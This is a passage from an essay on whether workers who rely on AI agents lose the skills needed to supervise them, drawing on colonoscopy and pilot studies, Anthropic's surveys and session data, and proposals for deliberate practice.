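The conclusion holds only if experts lose the skills they need for supervision. A developer might forget how to write a database query from memory but still recognise a badly organised table.

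Agents have taken over much of the coding. In August 2025, the 132 engineers and researchers in Anthropic's survey estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and they kept most design decisions for themselves.

Reviewing code could replace some of the lost practice. One Anthropic employee estimated that their job had become at least 70% reviewing and revising code. But people may be getting less practice at reviewing each other's code. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), 48 programmers rated the same statements for work with and without AI. For reviewing other developers' pull requests, 18 gave a lower rating with AI and none gave a higher one.

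### Doctors who used AI every other day or so

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, doctors worked with or without the software depending on the date.

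The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

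Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer growths. A gastroenterologist in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months and suggests that their habits changed instead.

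Two details also fit poorly with the idea that skills fade through disuse. The doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of unaided practice. And when they did use AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found before AI was introduced. Earlier trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become less attentive in general, or changes in patients and workload explain part of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who often use AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

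Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, on other days in the same period | Without AI, after giving it up |
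|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | No data |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | No data | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | No data | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided rate changed significantly, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

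The studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. A doctor who is used to having suspicious spots marked might look less carefully on a day without the software, then readjust once it is gone for good. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though the doctors might have improved over that time anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

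### What pilots forget

Research on pilots gives more detail about which skills fade. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. They could still handle the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly. But they had become much worse at remembering procedures, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

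Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in 16 working airline pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator while the researchers took away different parts of the automation. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to move the controls turned off.

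The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Almost all could operate the older navigation equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

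The researchers also disabled the warning system and planted instrument faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Five of the 12 never checked the other altimeters. Reviewers can make a similar mistake if they sense something odd in a diff but don't open the customer table to check.

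Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown with less automation, so they can't say how much skill the pilots had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that people keep these skills by actively following what the automation does, but easily distracted pilots might have done worse anyway.

If programming resembles flying in this respect, a developer who has supervised agents for two years will still be able to write a simple function. She may have more trouble working out why a reset changed the wrong customer's password, a skill closer to what supervision requires.

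### Programmers and writers

No published study seems to have tested experienced programmers or professional writers without AI before and after months of working with it. Shen and Tamkin's trial, which *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites as a sign that skills are eroding, measured how much people learned about a new programming library, not how much skill they lost.

Such a study would also be hard to run, because the people who rely on AI most are probably the hardest to recruit. Some developers stayed out of METR's second trial rather than work without AI. Employers also can't easily detect a loss of skill from finished work. When Balepur and colleagues had students build web games with an agent, the agent masked differences in the students' background skill.

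Most of what researchers know about experienced workers therefore comes from the workers' own accounts. Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, who disagreed about whether they were losing skills. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but expected to get the skills back if they were ever needed. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Some missed what they used to learn about a system by accident while debugging, from reading documentation and code that didn't solve the problem.

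These people were early adopters speaking to their own employer about its product, and their answers weren't anonymous. They used models from mid-2025, and the company's engineers now delegate far more.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. They described a shift from producing material to checking and combining it. People can put less thought into a task without losing the ability to think about it, and doing so is often sensible when the task is routine. But people who check less because they trust the AI may miss mistakes even if their skills are intact.

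The closest evidence for writers is *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026), a survey of 403 professionals. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills. Those who saw it mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but also habits that the researchers associate with skills getting worse over time. The researchers asked about skill maintenance partly because people may not know how much skill they have lost, so the survey can't show whether anyone's writing got worse.

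### Who succeeds with an agent

Even if coding skills fade, supervisors may not need all of them. In its June 2026 analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task and judge whether the session succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user achieved what they set out to do and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

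| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the task seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

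People in software jobs did only slightly better than others, with verified success in about 30% of sessions compared with 26%. In sessions that changed code, the rates were 34% and 29%. Managers did slightly better than software workers, but that may be because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

Together, these results suggest that supervising a coding agent depends more on knowing the subject than on practice at coding, because Anthropic's expertise rating doesn't depend on being able to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce and notices the case it gets wrong. Most people keep this knowledge by doing the parts of their job that the coding agent hasn't taken over.

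The model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, which weakens the evidence. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. The comparison between occupations also mixes different kinds of work, since an accountant's script and a payment system can each count as one success.

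More importantly, a session's success doesn't measure how well the developer supervised the agent. The theatre's password reset would count as a verified success, because its tests passed and the developer saved the code and was satisfied. If she had noticed the shared addresses and abandoned the change, she would have supervised the agent better, but the session would probably have counted as a failure. Anthropic says it can't observe what happens to the code afterwards, so the figures can't show whether the code's design will cause trouble a year later.

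In the theatre's case, different faults call for different knowledge. The last column is a judgement, not a measurement.

| What someone has to notice | What they need to know | Whether they lose practice when an agent writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Some couples share an email address | How the theatre's customers behave | No, because box-office staff deal with customers every day |
| The page resets whichever account comes first | How to read and trace code | Yes, unless they still read and debug some of it |
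| The table will cause trouble when customers change address | How design choices turn out | Yes, if the agent also chooses the design and repairs the damage |
| A bracket is missing | The language's syntax | Yes, but tools find the mistake |

The box-office manager could find the first problem without any programming skill. Someone needs design judgement to foresee the third problem, and Anthropic's data provide almost no evidence about whether coding practice helps people keep that judgement.

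### The comparison with compilers and calculators

Programmers have lost skills before and hardly missed them. Early programmers set physical switches, wrote instructions for a particular machine and managed its memory by hand. Compilers and higher-level languages took over most of that work, which freed programmers to build larger things. One Anthropic engineer was glad to have learned how to build basic data structures by hand but no longer considered it important. Lee and colleagues mention that arithmetic teachers once objected to calculators out of a similar concern about losing skills.

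Another engineer argued that people worry about getting "rusty" only because they assume that coding will someday go back to how it was. If it doesn't, developers who practise syntax are wasting their time. Agents may also come to supply the judgement that users now contribute. Anthropic suggests tracking whether experts' advantage over novices shrinks, which would be a sign of this.

The best reply is that compilers and calculators are predictable. A calculator gives 391 for 17 × 23 every time. The definition of a programming language fixes what a program has to do, so programmers can reason about the program without reading its machine code. But an agent could organise the theatre's reset codes by email address on Monday and by account number on Tuesday, and follow its instruction both times. The instruction leaves that choice open, so someone has to judge what the agent chose.

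A compiler also leaves the programmer to decide what the program does for its users. She practises design each time she makes a choice like whether to use email addresses or account numbers. With an agent, she can leave these choices to it as well as the coding.

A supervisor may not need to be able to code, even though agents are unpredictable. The theatre's manager can't predict or check what her developer writes. She relies on the developer's record and on being able to hold the developer responsible. People could come to trust agents on their record too, but they would have to re-establish that trust with each new model, and a good record on small changes is weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones.

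The comparison works best where a program can check the result against an exact statement, as Lean does with proofs. People can then safely lose the ability to check each step by hand, provided they can still tell whether the statement is the right one. It also works for syntax and routine code, where mistakes show up quickly. It is much weaker for diagnosis and design, at least while agents make mistakes that tests don't catch.

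One Anthropic engineer pointed out that most programmers lost their deep understanding of how computers handle memory when they moved to higher-level languages. This did little harm because enough specialists kept that understanding to build the compilers and operating systems that everyone else relies on.

### Where the next experts would come from

The theatre's developer may keep her skills until she retires, but then someone will have to replace her. The title of The Next Web's *Never-skilling* refers to novices who never become good at their work, and the article notes that companies are already hiring fewer novices. Agents now do many of the small repairs and simple features that junior developers used to learn on. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, 12 of the 14 respondents with under five years of programming experience had spent at most two years programming without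 AI.

A senior engineer at Anthropic said they knew what an answer should look like because they had learned software engineering "the hard way", and that a junior engineer would need deliberate effort to avoid blindly accepting the model's output. Another was sad to get fewer questions from juniors, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts. Each year 40 retire, and 40 juniors who started ten years earlier replace them. If companies halve their hiring of juniors today, there will still be 1,000 experts in ten years. After that, the number falls by 20 a year. If companies notice then and go back to hiring 40 juniors a year, the new juniors will take ten years to become experts, by which time only 800 experts will be left.

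Each company also has a reason to leave training to others, because a junior it trains can take a job elsewhere. But the profession may need far fewer than 1,000 experts by then. Agents are improving so quickly that nobody can say with confidence what supervising them will require in ten years. Still, a shortage would take so long to correct that it makes sense to keep training some juniors, even if they may not be needed.

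Medicine has the same gap in its evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped these doctors find more adenomas, but how it affects their later work without AI is the priority question for future research, according to the paper. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but no significant gain remained after they stopped.

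### Practice as a remedy

Some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve a problem themselves to maintain their skills, even when they know Claude could do it. This need not take much time. If an agent doubles a developer's output and she works without it for 5% of her time, her total output falls by 2.5%. The loss can't exceed 5%, however fast the agent is.

Nobody seems to have tested whether that would be enough for a programmer. For pilots, the 1971 experiment suggested that well-learned manual skills need only occasional practice, while cognitive skills need it more often, even when well learned. US aviation rules follow a similar pattern. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but they may not fly by instruments after more than six months of inactivity. The Polish study is a reason for caution, because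 the doctors' unaided detection fell even though they worked without AI almost half the time.

The kind of practice may matter as much as the amount. Seven of the 16 airline pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, but those seven handled the planted faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. The comparison is weak because it involved so few pilots, but it is some reason to vary the exercises.

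Simulators make such exercises possible. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on keeping skills, points out that soldiers have to stay prepared for tasks they may never perform for real. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators could help pilots maintain their cognitive skills. For supervisors of coding agents, simulated practice is only a proposal. A colleague could plant a new fault in a copy of the theatre's site every month and have the developer find it without AI. If the faults were about equally difficult, her results over a year would also show whether she was losing skill. Nobody has yet measured skill loss in programmers.

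People can also predict a result before they read it. Before opening the diff, the developer could write down which tables she expects the agent to change and how the site will find the right account. If she wrote "by account number", the column of email addresses would stand out. The nearest tested method is cognitive forcing. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to wait for the AI's answer or interact with it accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got simple explanations. The experiment tested reliance on AI, not whether people kept their skills, and it didn't involve reviewing code.

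Watching the agent more closely while it works might also help, but Casner and colleagues, like Bainbridge, doubt that people can keep their attention on an automated system that rarely fails.

The agent could provide some of the practice. *Agents That Teach* proposes agents that help developers learn as they work, replacing what they used to pick up by searching for answers and comparing solutions. The idea is untested. An agent that stops to teach takes longer to finish, so developers with a deadline may well switch the teaching off.
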